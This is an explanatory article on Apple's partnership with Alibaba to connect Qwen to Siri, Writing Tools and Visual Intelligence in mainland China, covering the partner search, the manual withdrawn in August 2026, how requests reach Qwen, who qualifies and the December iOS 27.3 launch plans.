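# Apple's brief disclosure that Alibaba's Qwen would work with Siri in China

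## Why did Apple need a Chinese AI partner for Siri?

On 8 August 2026 Apple posted a Chinese-language guide on its support site explaining how Mac users in mainland China could connect Siri, its voice assistant, to Qwen, an AI service from the Chinese technology group Alibaba. The guide was gone by the next day, according to MacRumors' *Apple Briefly Posts China Guide for Connecting Siri to Qwen AI* (2026). According to Gizchina's *iOS 27.3 Is Almost Here, and iPhone Duo Owners Win Big* (2026), developers have since received a Qwen connection for iPhones to test, and Apple plans to release it to the Chinese public in December with iOS 27.3. That update to the iPhone's operating system was in its third test version on 4 December.

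In many other countries, Siri can pass difficult questions to ChatGPT, the chatbot from the US company OpenAI. It can't do this in China, where neither ChatGPT nor Google's Gemini is available. Any company that offers generative AI (software that produces text, images or other material on request) to the public there must be on the internet regulator's list of approved providers, according to *Apple Intelligence wins China approval, with Alibaba's AI model powering the rollout* (Tolomia, 2026). A press report on the site OODA Loop from the first half of 2024 said that more than 40 models had been approved, none of them from a foreign developer.

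It is less clear whether this legally required Apple to take a Chinese partner. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple strikes deal to bring AI to China, rejects DeepSeek option*, Apple could launch AI features in China only with a Chinese company. AppleInsider said only that launching alone would be difficult and that working with a local partner would be easier. The lack of foreign names on the list does not prove a ban, because nobody knew in early 2024 whether any foreign company had applied for approval. For a phone maker, the result was much the same with or without a formal ban. South Korea's Samsung was already selling Galaxy phones that used Gemini abroad and Ernie, a model from the Chinese search company Baidu, for some AI features in China.

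### Siri, Apple Intelligence and Qwen

Siri responds to spoken or typed requests on Apple's devices by answering questions or doing tasks such as setting a timer or sending a message. In June 2026 Apple introduced a rebuilt assistant called Siri AI, but Qwen connects to the older Siri. MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) lists Siri AI among the features missing from the December launch in China.

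Apple Intelligence is Apple's name for the generative AI features in its operating systems. Apple released the first of them on 28 October 2024 in free updates for the iPhone, iPad and Mac (Apple, 2024). They included summaries of notifications and emails, a tool that removes unwanted objects from photos, and Writing Tools, which rewrites, proofreads and summarises text in almost any app. Siri could now follow users who stumbled over their words and keep track of context from one request to the next.

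Apple offered the features in most regions of the world from the first day to users who had a recent enough device and set both it and Siri to US English, although press accounts such as Euronews' *Apple begins AI trial in China, powered by Alibaba* (2026) describe this as a US launch. Mainland China had to wait, and language does not explain why. Apple had scheduled support for simplified Chinese for April 2025, but for users outside China, as AppleInsider noted.

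At launch, these features ran on Apple's own models. Many of the models worked entirely on the user's device, so a message or photo did not have to leave it. Heavier requests went to larger models on Apple's servers, through a system called Private Cloud Compute. Apple says it neither stores nor sees the user's data there, and it lets independent experts inspect the servers' code.

Qwen is Alibaba's family of generative AI models. According to Eduardo Baptista's Reuters report on the August guide, they can create text and images and analyse documents, photos and other material. Qwen is also the name of the consumer service Alibaba has built on the models, which has its own user accounts. Similarly, OpenAI's ChatGPT is a service built on its GPT models.

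### Built-in models and outside services

On 11 December 2024, about six weeks after the first Apple Intelligence features came out, Apple added ChatGPT to Siri and Writing Tools (Apple, 2024). The company now calls this kind of connection an extension, an optional link through which its software can send a request to another company's AI service.

The ChatGPT extension is off by default. Once it is on, a request such as "Ask ChatGPT to write a poem" goes straight to OpenAI's service, according to Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*. For any other request, Apple's software first checks whether ChatGPT might have a useful answer. If so, Siri asks the user for permission to send the request, then presents the reply. Users can turn off this confirmation step.

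The division of labour is clearer in Writing Tools. Apple's models edit existing text, for example by proofreading or shortening an email. A separate command, Compose, sends a description to ChatGPT, which writes new text from it. ChatGPT is also available in Visual Intelligence, which answers questions about what the camera shows. There, ChatGPT can explain a complicated diagram from class notes, for instance. Proofreading, summaries and photo editing all work without the ChatGPT extension. If users enable it and sign in to a ChatGPT account, OpenAI's data policies apply to whatever is sent to ChatGPT.

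According to OpenAI's *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence*, the ChatGPT extension works only where both Apple Intelligence and ChatGPT are available. Mainland China had neither, so Apple needed models that the regulator would accept for the built-in features, and another outside service to handle the requests that go to ChatGPT elsewhere.

Alibaba has filled the second gap. According to its announcement of 31 October 2026, carried in Xinhua's *Alibaba's Qwen AI model to integrate into Apple Intelligence in landmark partnership* (2026), Chinese users will be able to call on Qwen in Siri, Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence, the same three places where ChatGPT appears abroad. Alibaba's role in the built-in features is less clear. It was only in August 2026 that The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that Apple had trained its own model for China with Alibaba's support. Press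 reports from 2024 and early 2025 mostly refer to "AI features" in general, so it is hard to tell how much of the work Apple wanted Baidu, and later Alibaba, to do.

### The search for a partner, 2023 to 2025

Most of what the public knows about Apple's search for a Chinese AI partner comes from The Information, a US subscription technology news site whose reporters relied on unnamed sources. Other outlets, including 9to5Mac and AppleInsider, repeated its findings, so many articles can depend on the accounts of one or two people. Apple and Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the most important of these reports, according to Business Recorder's *Apple teams up with Alibaba to bring AI features for iPhones*.

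Apple began testing models from leading Chinese developers in 2023 and chose Baidu as its primary partner in 2024, according to two unnamed people cited in a report by The Information, which the technology blogger John Gruber (2025) quoted. Baidu was a natural first candidate. It had released its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, and by the end of that year it claimed more than 100 million users, according to Fortune (2025). Ernie Bot also already had the regulator's approval. But in the first half of 2024, people familiar with the talks still called them exploratory, according to the report on OODA Loop.

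By December 2024, engineers from Apple and Baidu were having trouble adapting Baidu's large language models for iPhones that Apple meant to sell with AI features in China the following year. One person with direct knowledge of the project told The Information that the models struggled to understand prompts and to give accurate answers in situations common among iPhone users. The two companies also reportedly disagreed over privacy. According to AppleInsider's summary, Baidu wanted more access to user data to improve its results, and Apple refused. TechNode (2025), a site that covers Chinese technology, also mentioned delays on Baidu's side.

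The complaint about quality comes from one person, who was describing models still being adapted to Apple's needs, so it is weak evidence of how well they performed in Baidu's own products. But it is consistent with Apple's decision to look elsewhere afterward.

Apple had commercial reasons to bring AI features to China quickly. Its annual shipments there fell by 17% in 2024, and its domestic rival Vivo replaced it as the country's top smartphone vendor, according to Canalys figures in MacRumors' *Apple Partners With Alibaba to Bring iPhone AI Features to China* (2025). Huawei, another domestic rival, had been selling phones with AI tools since 2024. On an earnings call in January 2025, Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, said that results had been better in the markets where Apple Intelligence was available. His comparison cannot show how many sales Apple lost in China because it lacked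 these features, since the company also faced unusually strong local competition there.

In the same month that the Baidu trouble became public, Apple reportedly talked to Tencent, the owner of WeChat, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It also tested a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese startup then drawing worldwide attention for developing AI at a much lower cost than its rivals. Apple turned DeepSeek down, reportedly because its team lacked the manpower and experience to support such a large customer. It is less certain why Apple didn't choose Tencent or ByteDance. AppleInsider concluded that their models "weren't good enough", but this looks like the site's own inference, and the Reuters account in Business Recorder gives no reason.

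On 11 February 2025 The Information reported that Apple had chosen Alibaba, citing one person with direct knowledge of the decision. The person said the two companies had already submitted jointly developed features to China's internet regulator.

Alibaba reportedly appealed to Apple partly because of its data. The company holds vast records of how people in China shop and pay, which could help it train models and offer more personalised services. This is compatible with Apple's reported efforts to guard its users' data in the quarrel with Baidu, because Baidu reportedly wanted information from Apple's customers, whereas Alibaba had already gathered its records through its own businesses. Both explanations come from unnamed people, so they deserve less confidence than the fact that Apple chose Alibaba.

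On 13 February 2025 Joe Tsai, Alibaba's co-founder and chairman, told the World Government Summit in Dubai that Apple had chosen Alibaba after talking to a number of companies in China. MacRumors quoted him as saying, "They want to use our AI to power their phones." He also called it an honour to do business with Apple.

Tsai confirmed both the partnership and the competition for it. In the quoted remarks, he did not name the other candidates or explain why Apple preferred Alibaba. "Power their phones" could have meant running the built-in features, providing an optional service like ChatGPT, or some mix of the two.

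Apple may have kept Baidu as a partner after choosing Alibaba. 9to5Mac had suggested that Baidu might no longer be involved, but on 14 February TechNode (2025) reported that Apple would keep working with both companies under non-exclusive agreements that reduced its dependence on any one supplier. Apple had still not shared any concrete plan for bringing its AI features to China.

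## What did Apple publish in August 2026, and why did it disappear?

Nearly 18 months after Joe Tsai's remarks in Dubai, Apple published its own description of how its software would work with Qwen. It was a chapter in the Chinese Mac user manual titled "Use Qwen with Apple Intelligence on Mac". Journalists found it on Apple's website on Saturday, 8 August 2026, and their reports mention no accompanying announcement.

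The chapter is no longer on Apple's site, and no archived copy has surfaced. Screenshots and quoted passages survive in Chinese news reports, and Reuters published a summary. These accounts agree on most points but differ on who could have used the feature.

### Less than a day online

The Chinese technology site ifanr published *国行苹果 AI 现身官网* (2026) at 17:22 Beijing time. MacRumors credits Reuters with spotting the guide first, but Baptista's Reuters report carries only a date, so it is uncertain which outlet was first. It is also unclear how long the page had been up when ifanr published, since ifanr wrote only that Apple had updated the guide recently.

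Larger outlets followed that evening. The financial newspaper National Business Daily described the page as a formal announcement by Apple in its headline, *苹果官宣Mac接入阿里千问AI* (2026). The guide was gone by 09:11 the next morning, and DoNews' *苹果中国官网删除 Apple 智能接入阿里千问使用手册* reported that the original link no longer worked. Apple therefore took the guide down less than 16 hours after ifanr's report, probably overnight.

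Later that morning the page had content again. According to Cailian Press's *苹果中国官网，下架阿里千问手册* (2026), it had gone back to an earlier chapter on using ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence, which is of little use to readers in mainland China. This suggests that Apple had restored the previous version of the page rather than editing the new one.

Apple did not explain any of this at the time. Wang (2026) contacted the company for National Business Daily on the morning of 9 August and had no answer when *苹果中国官网，已删除Apple智能接入阿里千问手册* went online shortly before noon. An Apple customer service employee told Wang by phone that Apple tells its staff about new features in advance and had told them nothing about this one, so the launch would need more time. TechNode carried a similar statement, taken from the Chinese site IT Home.

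Alibaba did not comment either, according to *上线仅一天，苹果中国官网下线Apple智能使用阿里千问* (Lin, 2026), a report by the Southern Metropolis Daily's video service. Lin also found that Apple's website still listed Apple Intelligence as unavailable on devices bought in mainland China.

The customer service statement is reasonable evidence that Apple wasn't about to launch the feature within days, but it doesn't show why the page disappeared. The employee was relying on the lack of a notice, and nothing in the answer suggests they knew what had happened to the manual.

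### What the guide covered

Apple said Siri could use Qwen to give more detailed answers to some requests, such as questions about photos and documents, and that Writing Tools could use it to create text or images from a description. Eastmoney's *苹果官网：Mac电脑可配合苹果智能使用千问* (2026), a republished story from the Shanghai news site The Paper, quoted one of Apple's examples. In it, a user opens a PDF of a house inspection report in Preview, the Mac's document viewer, and asks Siri to have Qwen summarise it.

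The feature was optional. To use it, people had to turn on the Qwen extension and sign in to a Qwen account, according to Baptista. By contrast, Apple's *Turn on ChatGPT on Mac* says people can send requests to ChatGPT without signing in. Apple also wrote in the August guide that Alibaba could not use the submitted material to train its models.

The extension required macOS 26.6 or a later version of the Mac's operating system. Apple then listed three situations in which it would be available:

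- The user is in mainland China and has an Apple account registered there.
- The user is in mainland China and has not signed in to an Apple account.
- The Mac was bought in mainland China.

According to the wording that National Business Daily copied from the page on 8 August, any one of these conditions was enough. After the guide had gone, Wang and Lin both wrote that a user needed a mainland Mac, a mainland account and a location in mainland China, all at once. The earlier wording is more likely to be right, because Ifanr gave the same three separate situations while the page was still up, and so did the Beijing News reporter Zhang (2026), in *国行部分苹果Mac机型可配合Apple智能使用千问*.

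Under the earlier wording, someone in Shanghai with a mainland Apple account could use Qwen on a Mac bought in Hong Kong or the United States. A Mac bought in Shanghai would qualify with any Apple account, apparently even abroad. A visitor with a foreign Mac and a foreign Apple account would not qualify. The later version would often have excluded both the mainland account holder with a foreign Mac and the owner of a Mac bought in Shanghai.

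The guide covered only the Mac. Zhang checked the Chinese manuals for the iPhone and iPad that evening and found nothing about Qwen. Apple also did not name the Qwen model that would answer requests. Alibaba had released Qwen3.8-Max that week, but Baptista found nothing in the guide connecting it with the Mac.

Apple also gave no launch date. The feature was not yet available, even to users with up-to-date software, though the reference to macOS 26.6 could suggest that it was. Ifanr found that in the latest test version of macOS 27, the next major release, the settings menu for Chinese users still had only an entry called "Siri". Apple's published instructions began in a menu called "Apple Intelligence & Siri", according to The Paper.

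### What was new

The companies' partnership, including their plans for the Mac, was already public three weeks before the guide appeared. TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen to be integrated into Apple Intelligence* (2026) reported Alibaba's mid-July 2026 announcement that Qwen would become part of Apple Intelligence for Chinese users of the iPhone, iPad, Mac and Vision Pro headset. Alibaba promised that people would be able to use Qwen to understand text and images and to generate content without switching between apps.

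But all of this had come from Alibaba. Wang described the guide as the first official Apple document to state that Apple Intelligence could use Qwen, and the Chinese technology outlet Zhidx called it Apple's first official confirmation. Wang's narrower description seems correct. When Apple commented on its Chinese plans in March 2026, it mentioned regulatory approval but, in the published accounts, named no partner. The entry Chinese regulators published in July was for a model called "Apple Intelligence", registered by an Apple subsidiary in Shanghai.

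"Confirmation" fits less well, because a company normally stands by what it confirms. Apple withdrew this page within a day, and its customer service staff then said that the feature did not exist yet. A reader on 9 August could conclude that Apple had prepared for a Qwen connection on the Mac, but not that it had committed to releasing one.

Neither Tsai's remarks nor Alibaba's July statement had made Qwen's role clear. Apple's guide gave Qwen the same role that ChatGPT has outside China. This showed that at least part of Alibaba's contribution would be an extension, but it remained unclear who supplied the models for the built-in features.

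Many people took the guide as a sign that the launch was near. According to Wang, observers thought the Chinese version of Apple Intelligence was about to enter its final stage. Ifanr guessed it might arrive after Apple's September product event, but that turned out to be too early. MacRumors more cautiously called the guide the clearest signal so far about the Mac, but said it was unclear whether a release was imminent.

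### Two earlier false starts

Apple had twice before shown signs of a Chinese launch and then withdrawn them. In November 2025 it posted an Apple Intelligence feedback form on its website. Users could comment on Writing Tools, notification summaries, suggested replies and several other features, but had to enter a phone number beginning with +86, the country code for mainland China. None of the features was available there at the time.

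MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Expansion to China Progresses With New Feedback Form* suggested that Apple might bring the features to China with iOS 26.2, the last iPhone update of that year, if regulators had approved them. It noted that test versions of the update contained no sign of this. Apple then removed the form, and the features did not arrive with that update.

The second incident went much further because the software itself reached users. Early on 31 March 2026, people in mainland China with an iPhone 15 Pro or newer found that the "Siri" entry in their settings had changed to "Apple Intelligence and Siri". They could turn on the features and download the models. Users reported live translation, photo editing, writing tools and image generation, according to City News Service's *Apple Says Chinese Mainland iPhone AI Rollout Not Official* (2026). The menu entry soon vanished, and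 people who had downloaded the models lost access.

In *Apple Intelligence rolling out now in China, per user reports*, Christoffel first argued on 9to5Mac that the release was too widespread to be a mistake. He later added an update saying that it was one, citing Mark Gurman, a Bloomberg journalist who covers Apple. Gurman reported that the features had been ready for months and that Apple was apparently still waiting for approval. Apple World Today (2026) also quoted him as saying that there was "no imminent launch".

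Gurman had suspected an accident because Apple was unlikely to launch AI in one of its most important markets without an announcement, or in the middle of the night there. The software also seemed to rely on Google's reverse image search, which China blocks.

In screenshots from that night, users asked the system which model it was based on, and the answer was Baidu's Ernie. This is weak evidence of Baidu's involvement, because language models often give wrong answers about their own identity. But it is consistent with TechNode's 2025 report that Apple would keep working with Baidu as well as Alibaba.

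In March, unlike in August, Apple explained what had happened on the same day. It blamed a software glitch for the features' appearance, said it had fixed the problem, and added that their launch depended on regulatory approval.

### Why did Apple take the guide down?

The simplest explanation is that Apple published the guide too early by mistake. The Czech site Letem světem Applem took this view in its headline, *Apple omylem prozradil, jak chce v Číně vylepšit Siri* (2026), or "Apple accidentally revealed how it wants to improve Siri in China". The circumstances support this explanation. The guide appeared at a weekend, the software did not yet match the instructions, and another page on Apple's site still listed Apple Intelligence as unavailable in China. Two of Gurman's arguments about March also apply, since Apple again made no announcement and the product did not look ready for Chinese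 users.

Even if Apple posted the guide by mistake, that doesn't explain what it was still waiting for. Liu Dingding, a technology analyst, told the Chinese newspaper Global Times that the removal could reflect technical adjustments still tied to the regulatory process, rather than a full reversal. MacRumors, which paraphrased his remarks, did not suggest he had inside knowledge. But there was a visible gap in Apple's paperwork, since the registration that regulators had published in July covered only the iPhone and the guide was for the Mac. Wang also pointed out that after registration, a company still has to adapt its product and clear further regulatory steps before launch.

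These two explanations are compatible. If both are right, Apple repeated its March mistake on a smaller scale, accidentally releasing something while it was still waiting to be able to offer the service. But nobody has shown that a regulator objected to the guide or asked Apple to remove it. Apple could just as well have noticed the news coverage and taken the page down itself.

Apple might also have changed its plans in August, as it had earlier when it replaced Baidu with Alibaba as its main partner. The later announcement makes this much less likely. On 31 October the state-owned newspaper China Daily reported the coming release under the headline *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026), so Apple had not dropped Qwen.

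Apple may still have made a smaller change of plan. The August guide was for Macs with macOS 26.6, while the December release is for iPhones with iOS 27.3, part of the next generation of Apple's software. Apple may have meant to offer Qwen on the Mac during the summer, then decided to begin with the iPhone, for which it already had a registration. Or the version number may have been left over from an older draft. Apple has not publicly explained the removal, and the October announcement does not show which happened.

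## How does Siri pass a request to Qwen?

Siri sends a request to Qwen only after the user has set up the extension and agreed to use it. Apple described this process for the Mac in the guide it withdrew in August, and developers have been able to try it on iPhones since 4 November. ifanr's *实测 iPhone 国行 AI* (2026) and DoNews' *一文看清楚：iPhone 国行 AI主要有哪些功能* describe that first test version in especially close detail. They are not fully independent, because DoNews summarised tests by APPSO, an ifanr publication.

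The process closely follows Apple's ChatGPT extension, so Apple's ChatGPT support pages help fill in steps that the Chinese accounts skip. The Qwen version could differ on those steps.

### Setting up the extension

In the August guide, setup began in a Mac settings menu called "Apple Intelligence & Siri". Setting up ChatGPT is similar. Apple says users on macOS 27 open System Settings, then click Siri, ChatGPT and Set Up.

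In August, the longer menu name was missing from a test version of macOS 27, which was slight evidence that the feature was missing too. That evidence is weaker given OpenAI's instructions, which show that the longer name belongs to version 26 of Apple's systems and that version 27 just uses "Siri".

The clearest difference between the two extensions is whether users need an account. ChatGPT users need one only to save requests to their ChatGPT history or use paid features, whereas Qwen users needed one according to the August guide. On the iPhone, users can also sign in with their Apple account and hide their email address from Alibaba, according to ifanr's *刚刚，国行 Apple 智能官宣，但满血 SiriAI 还得等* (2026). Those who use a Qwen account can later find their Siri requests in the Qwen app.

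MacDailyNews lists the same two ways of signing in, and neither outlet mentions a way to use Qwen without an account. If there is none, Siri users in China will have to sign in to use Qwen, though users in the UK can use ChatGPT without an account.

Users may not have to open the settings first. In ifanr's test, Siri responded to a question by offering to use Qwen and said that this required signing in. Siri can suggest ChatGPT in the same way to people who have not set it up, unless they turn off the Setup Prompts option.

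### Which requests go to Qwen?

Siri handles simple requests itself. In one of Apple's examples, a user starts asking for an alarm, changes it to a 10-minute timer and then decides on 15 minutes, and Siri starts a 15-minute timer. In a similar Chinese example from DoNews, a user asks for a 7:00 alarm, moves it to 8:30 and adds a label. Neither request needs outside knowledge. STAR Market Daily's *国行苹果AI测试* (2026), which Forbes China republished, says that the Chinese version processes simple tasks on the phone, so a timer request should not reach Alibaba.

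The user can ask for Qwen by name, or Siri can suggest it, as with ChatGPT. In its public description of the ChatGPT extension, Apple doesn't explain what prompts Siri to suggest ChatGPT.

The beta tests give a rough idea of which requests Siri passes to Qwen. Siri answered ifanr's everyday questions and carried out direct commands to change settings. But when the tester asked for a four-day travel plan for Jiuzhaigou, a national park in Sichuan province, Siri offered to pass the request to Qwen.

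But Siri doesn't hand over every difficult request. It still failed when ifanr put two tasks into one sentence or asked for more complex control of the phone. Qwen would be little help with such requests because, according to published descriptions, the extension gives the user an answer, text or an image and does not operate the phone's other apps.

Outside China, people who use Siri AI, the rebuilt assistant, now have to ask for ChatGPT explicitly before Siri sends anything to OpenAI, and they can't turn off the confirmation step. The Chinese version keeps the older arrangement, in which Siri can suggest the outside service without being asked.

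### Following one PDF from request to answer

The August guide illustrates the steps with an example in which a Mac user asks Siri to have Qwen summarise a house inspection report. Apple's ChatGPT instructions contain almost the same example, but with a lease agreement, which suggests that Apple adapted the Qwen chapter from the ChatGPT one. The iPhone test version can also take questions about PDFs, photos and presentations, according to *iOS 27.3测试版上线* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Ifeng.

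Because the user has named Qwen, Siri does not need to decide whether Qwen would be useful. It should still ask for permission to send the file. With ChatGPT on version 26 of Apple's systems, a text-only request that begins with "Ask ChatGPT" goes through without further confirmation. Siri always asks before it sends a photo or document, even if the user has switched off confirmation for other requests.

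It is unclear whether Qwen users get this separate question about files. Alibaba said users could choose what information to share, according to Xinhua, and a separate question would fit that promise. But neither ifanr nor DoNews describes one in the beta. Apple probably kept it, because the rest of the process closely follows the ChatGPT version.

After the user agrees, Siri sends the request and the PDF to Alibaba's servers, where Qwen writes the summary. The summary then appears in Siri, so the user doesn't have to open the Qwen app.

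When ifanr's tester declined to use Qwen, Siri gave no answer. iPhone Life's *Use ChatGPT with Siri (iOS 18.2)* shows that when Apple first connected ChatGPT to the iPhone, the same prompt let people search the web instead. Apple may add a similar choice before the Chinese release, since ifanr was using the first test version.

How often Siri asks for consent may also differ between Qwen and ChatGPT. With the older Siri, users can switch off the consent pop-up for text requests to ChatGPT. Ifanr and STAR Market Daily both describe a consent pop-up for Qwen, but neither says whether users can switch it off.

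Siri took about seven or eight seconds to answer ifanr's travel question. The answer was disappointing, with only brief suggestions for hotels and sights, and the tester found it far worse than what the Qwen app gives for a direct question. One question on unfinished software isn't enough to judge Qwen's general quality in Siri, but it is a reason not to assume that Siri will give the same answers as Alibaba's own app. According to ifanr's October article, Alibaba is supplying several Qwen models and will keep updating them, so Siri and the app might not use the same model.

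APPSO found that users could continue in the Qwen app when shopping, sending a parcel or planning a trip. The app connects to services such as Alibaba's shopping site Taobao and the courier SF Express. In ifanr's test, however, the travel plan appeared in Siri. The difference is probably that Siri can display a written itinerary, while ordering or booking requires the services linked to the Qwen app.

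### Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence

In Writing Tools, the user decides which company's AI to use by choosing a command. "Qwen Compose" replaces the ChatGPT version's Compose command, and Apple's built-in features still do the editing. With ChatGPT, the user opens Writing Tools in a text field, selects Compose, describes the text and checks the result.

DoNews gives the example of an overworked employee who writes a blunt draft telling the boss that the targets are impossible and that the boss must either add staff or cut the workload. The employee can ask Qwen Compose to turn the draft into a tactful report that keeps both demands.

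An Ifanr tester tried a similar job with the built-in rewriting command. The tester wrote a curt message to someone who had missed a deadline and chose the "friendly" style, but the result still sounded stiff. A user unhappy with such a rewrite could try Qwen Compose, but that would send the message to Alibaba. STAR Market Daily says a consent pop-up also appears in Writing Tools when a user asks for new content.

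Apple's own commands also work in other companies' apps. Ifanr could open Writing Tools wherever there was a text box, including in WeChat, China's main messaging app, and in the workplace apps Feishu and DingTalk.

Visual Intelligence was not part of the August guide. On an iPhone, the user holds down the Camera Control button, points the camera at something and chooses one of three buttons:

- **Ask** sends the picture to Qwen with a question. A traveller could photograph an English menu and ask which dishes suit someone who doesn't eat seafood.
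- **Translate** translates the text in the picture.
- **Search** looks for similar images, by default with Baidu.

The Ask button works with Qwen as it does with ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, selecting it sends the picture to ChatGPT, and the user can then type or dictate another question. The user has already chosen the outside service, so Siri doesn't have to determine whether it would help.

The Search button can also use other apps on the phone. Ifanr's tester saw Dewu, a Chinese shopping app, in the list of search services and used it to find similar products on sale. The list also included a little-known app for looking up guitar chords. Ifanr concluded that Apple had probably opened this part of Visual Intelligence to outside developers. That would make it more open than the Ask button, for which testers mentioned only Qwen.

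### Who gets Qwen?

According to Ifanr's October article, an iPhone gets the mainland version of Apple Intelligence, which includes Qwen, if it is used in mainland China with a mainland Apple account, used there with no account, or bought there. The August guide gave the same three conditions for the Mac. An Apple account counts as a mainland account if its billing address is in mainland China.

This makes it more likely that one condition was also enough in August, as the first reports said. Otherwise Apple would have set much stricter rules for the Mac than for the iPhone.

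Alibaba's announcement was slightly different. As Xinhua reported it, Qwen will be available to people who buy a suitable iPhone in China, and to those whose location and Apple account are both in China. This leaves out people who are in the country but haven't signed in to an Apple account.

Alibaba may have left out a rare case for simplicity. Or these people may get the mainland version of Apple's features but not Qwen, since ifanr was describing all of those features and Alibaba only its own service. The first explanation is probably right unless Apple has changed its rules, because the August guide was specifically about Qwen and included Mac users who had not signed in.

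All users also need an iPhone 15 Pro or newer, and must set both the phone and Siri to simplified Chinese or English, according to MacDailyNews. iPad and Mac users have to wait for further approvals.

The table shows how the published rules apply to four common situations when the phone is recent enough and its owner has signed in to an Apple account.

| Phone and account | Place of use | Qwen? | What remains unclear |
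|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland phone, any account | Abroad | Yes | How well Qwen works from abroad |
| Foreign phone, foreign account | Visiting Shanghai | No | Whether ChatGPT stops working on arrival |
| Foreign phone, mainland account | Mainland China | Yes | Nothing in the published rules |
| Foreign phone, mainland account | Abroad | Unclear | Whether the phone keeps the mainland version after leaving China |

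A phone bought in mainland China keeps the Chinese version abroad, according to Ifanr and MacDailyNews, so its owner will not get ChatGPT in Siri by travelling. Switching to a foreign Apple account should not help either, because the rule applies to any phone bought in mainland China.

The visitor to Shanghai meets none of the three conditions, so the phone should keep the international version of Apple Intelligence. That doesn't guarantee access to ChatGPT, which is unavailable in mainland China. Apple doesn't say whether the ChatGPT extension switches off when a foreign user arrives. If the rules are read literally, the visitor could also move the phone to the mainland version by accident, by signing out of their Apple account while in Shanghai.

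The sources conflict most over a foreign phone with a mainland account. In China it qualifies for the mainland version because both the account and the location are Chinese. Abroad it no longer meets any of the three conditions, so it should presumably return to the international version. But ifanr also says that anyone using the mainland version will keep it after leaving the country, while MacDailyNews mentions this only for phones sold in mainland China. If ifanr is right, two people in Paris with the same foreign phone and mainland accounts could get different assistants because one of them had recently used the phone in China.

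## Does Alibaba's AI actually power Siri in China?

Alibaba's AI powers only part of Siri in China. Siri can get answers from Alibaba's Qwen if the user has turned the connection on, but Apple's software still handles simple tasks such as timers, and the other AI features reportedly run on Apple's own models. Alibaba's role may be larger than this, because Apple reportedly trained a model for China with Alibaba's support. Neither company has explained what that support was.

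### The October announcement

On Saturday, 31 October 2026, Apple announced on its Chinese website that the first Apple Intelligence features were coming to mainland China. Some Western reports date the announcement 30 October because it was still Friday in the United States. Developers could try the features from 4 November in a beta (test) version of the iPhone software, and the public would get them in December with iOS 27.3. Bloomberg had reported the December launch earlier in October (Constantin, 2026, *Apple confirms its AI features reach China in December, with Qwen*).

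This time Apple kept to its plan. The first beta arrived on 4 November Beijing time, according to TechNode's *Apple Intelligence enters developer beta in China with Qwen integration* (2026). The third beta followed on 1 December, and Sina's *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布* (2026) reported that the public version was still expected that month. Apple had not released it by 4 December.

MacDailyNews has the fullest list of what Chinese iPhone users will get:

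- Writing Tools, including the option to compose new text
- Live Translation, including through AirPods
- Clean Up, which removes unwanted objects from photos
- Genmoji, which makes new emoji from a description
- summaries of emails and notifications, and suggested replies
- Visual Intelligence
- photo searches in everyday language
- Type to Siri, for people who would rather not speak to it

Most of these features belong to the first generation of Apple Intelligence, which users elsewhere already have. On its support site, Apple promised China only "a core set" of features and said it was still working through regulatory requirements for the new ones. The biggest omission is Siri AI. China also won't get Spatial Reframing, which changes a photo's composition after it is taken. Apple also lists an improved Clean Up among the newer features, so Chinese users will presumably get the older version.

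Image Playground, Apple's tool for making pictures, is less certain to be missing from the December launch. MacDailyNews lists it as missing, but a note at the end of the same article says only that Apple is expected to leave it out. Chinese users should still be able to make pictures in Writing Tools, where, according to China Daily, Qwen can create images as well as text.

The features will work on the iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max, the iPhone 16 and later models, the iPhone Air and the folding iPhone Duo, but not on the standard iPhone 15. Apple says that supported devices bought before the launch can use the features too.

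### iPads, Macs and Vision Pro

The October announcement covered only iPhones. On 9 November the Shanghai internet regulator announced that Apple had completed its registration for tablets and laptops, according to the Chinese business news site Yicai. About a week later Apple made the features available to developers with Chinese iPads and Macs, in the second betas of iPadOS 27.3 and macOS 27.3.

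The supported devices are Macs and iPads with Apple's M-series chips, plus two versions of the iPad mini, according to JRJ's *苹果推送27.3版iPadOS与macOS测试版，Apple智能国行版扩展至国行iPad与Mac* (2026). JRJ, a Chinese finance site, labels this article as AI-generated, but MacRumors also reported the expansion to iPads and Macs. MacDailyNews wrote on 2 December that the iPad and Mac versions were still waiting for regulators, but that report appears to have been out of date.

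It is less clear when the public will get the features on these devices, because Apple's December date was for iPhones. All the betas are numbered 27.3, so Apple may well release the updates together, but it hasn't promised to. The status of desktop Macs is also unclear, since the regulator's notice mentions laptops, whereas JRJ's list covers any Mac with an M-series chip. JRJ also doesn't say whether developers can use Qwen on the Mac yet.

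The Vision Pro headset is further behind. Alibaba's July announcement included it, but the November registration did not.

### Apple's models and Qwen

Constantin wrote that the features "run on Apple's own models" and described Qwen as an optional addition available in Siri, Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence. Apple Intelligence works the same way elsewhere, with ChatGPT in place of Qwen. She linked to Apple's announcement but did not attribute the sentence about the models to Apple, so it is uncertain whether the company said this.

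A MacDailyNews article gives two accounts of Qwen's role. It first says Apple brought in Qwen, with reported help from Baidu, to power many features, including Clean Up, Live Translation and notification summaries. Later, it says Qwen replaces ChatGPT in Siri, Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence.

The second account has much better support. China Daily and TechNode name the same three places, and ifanr found Qwen there too in its tests. None of these outlets describes Qwen editing a photo or summarising a notification.

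According to China Daily, Apple promised to ask permission before sending requests to Qwen. This promise also makes the broader account unlikely. A phone may receive dozens of notifications a day, and if Qwen summarised them, Apple would have to ask each time or make an exception to its promise.

TechNode reported that people examining the fifth beta of iOS 27 found text, meant for users in mainland China, stating that the phone would process requests itself and not send them to Apple or a local company. If Apple keeps to this, the features the text describes can work without Alibaba's servers. But this was a beta, and Apple may process some requests differently at launch.

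That text does not name the local company that was to supply a "security mechanism" that Chinese phones must have. Alibaba is a plausible candidate, because Bloomberg reported in February 2025 that Apple would keep its own on-device models in China while Alibaba filtered their output. BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model* recounts that report. In that role, Alibaba would check answers written by Apple's models, so it could be involved in features that never use Qwen to write an answer.

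### The model Apple reportedly trained for China

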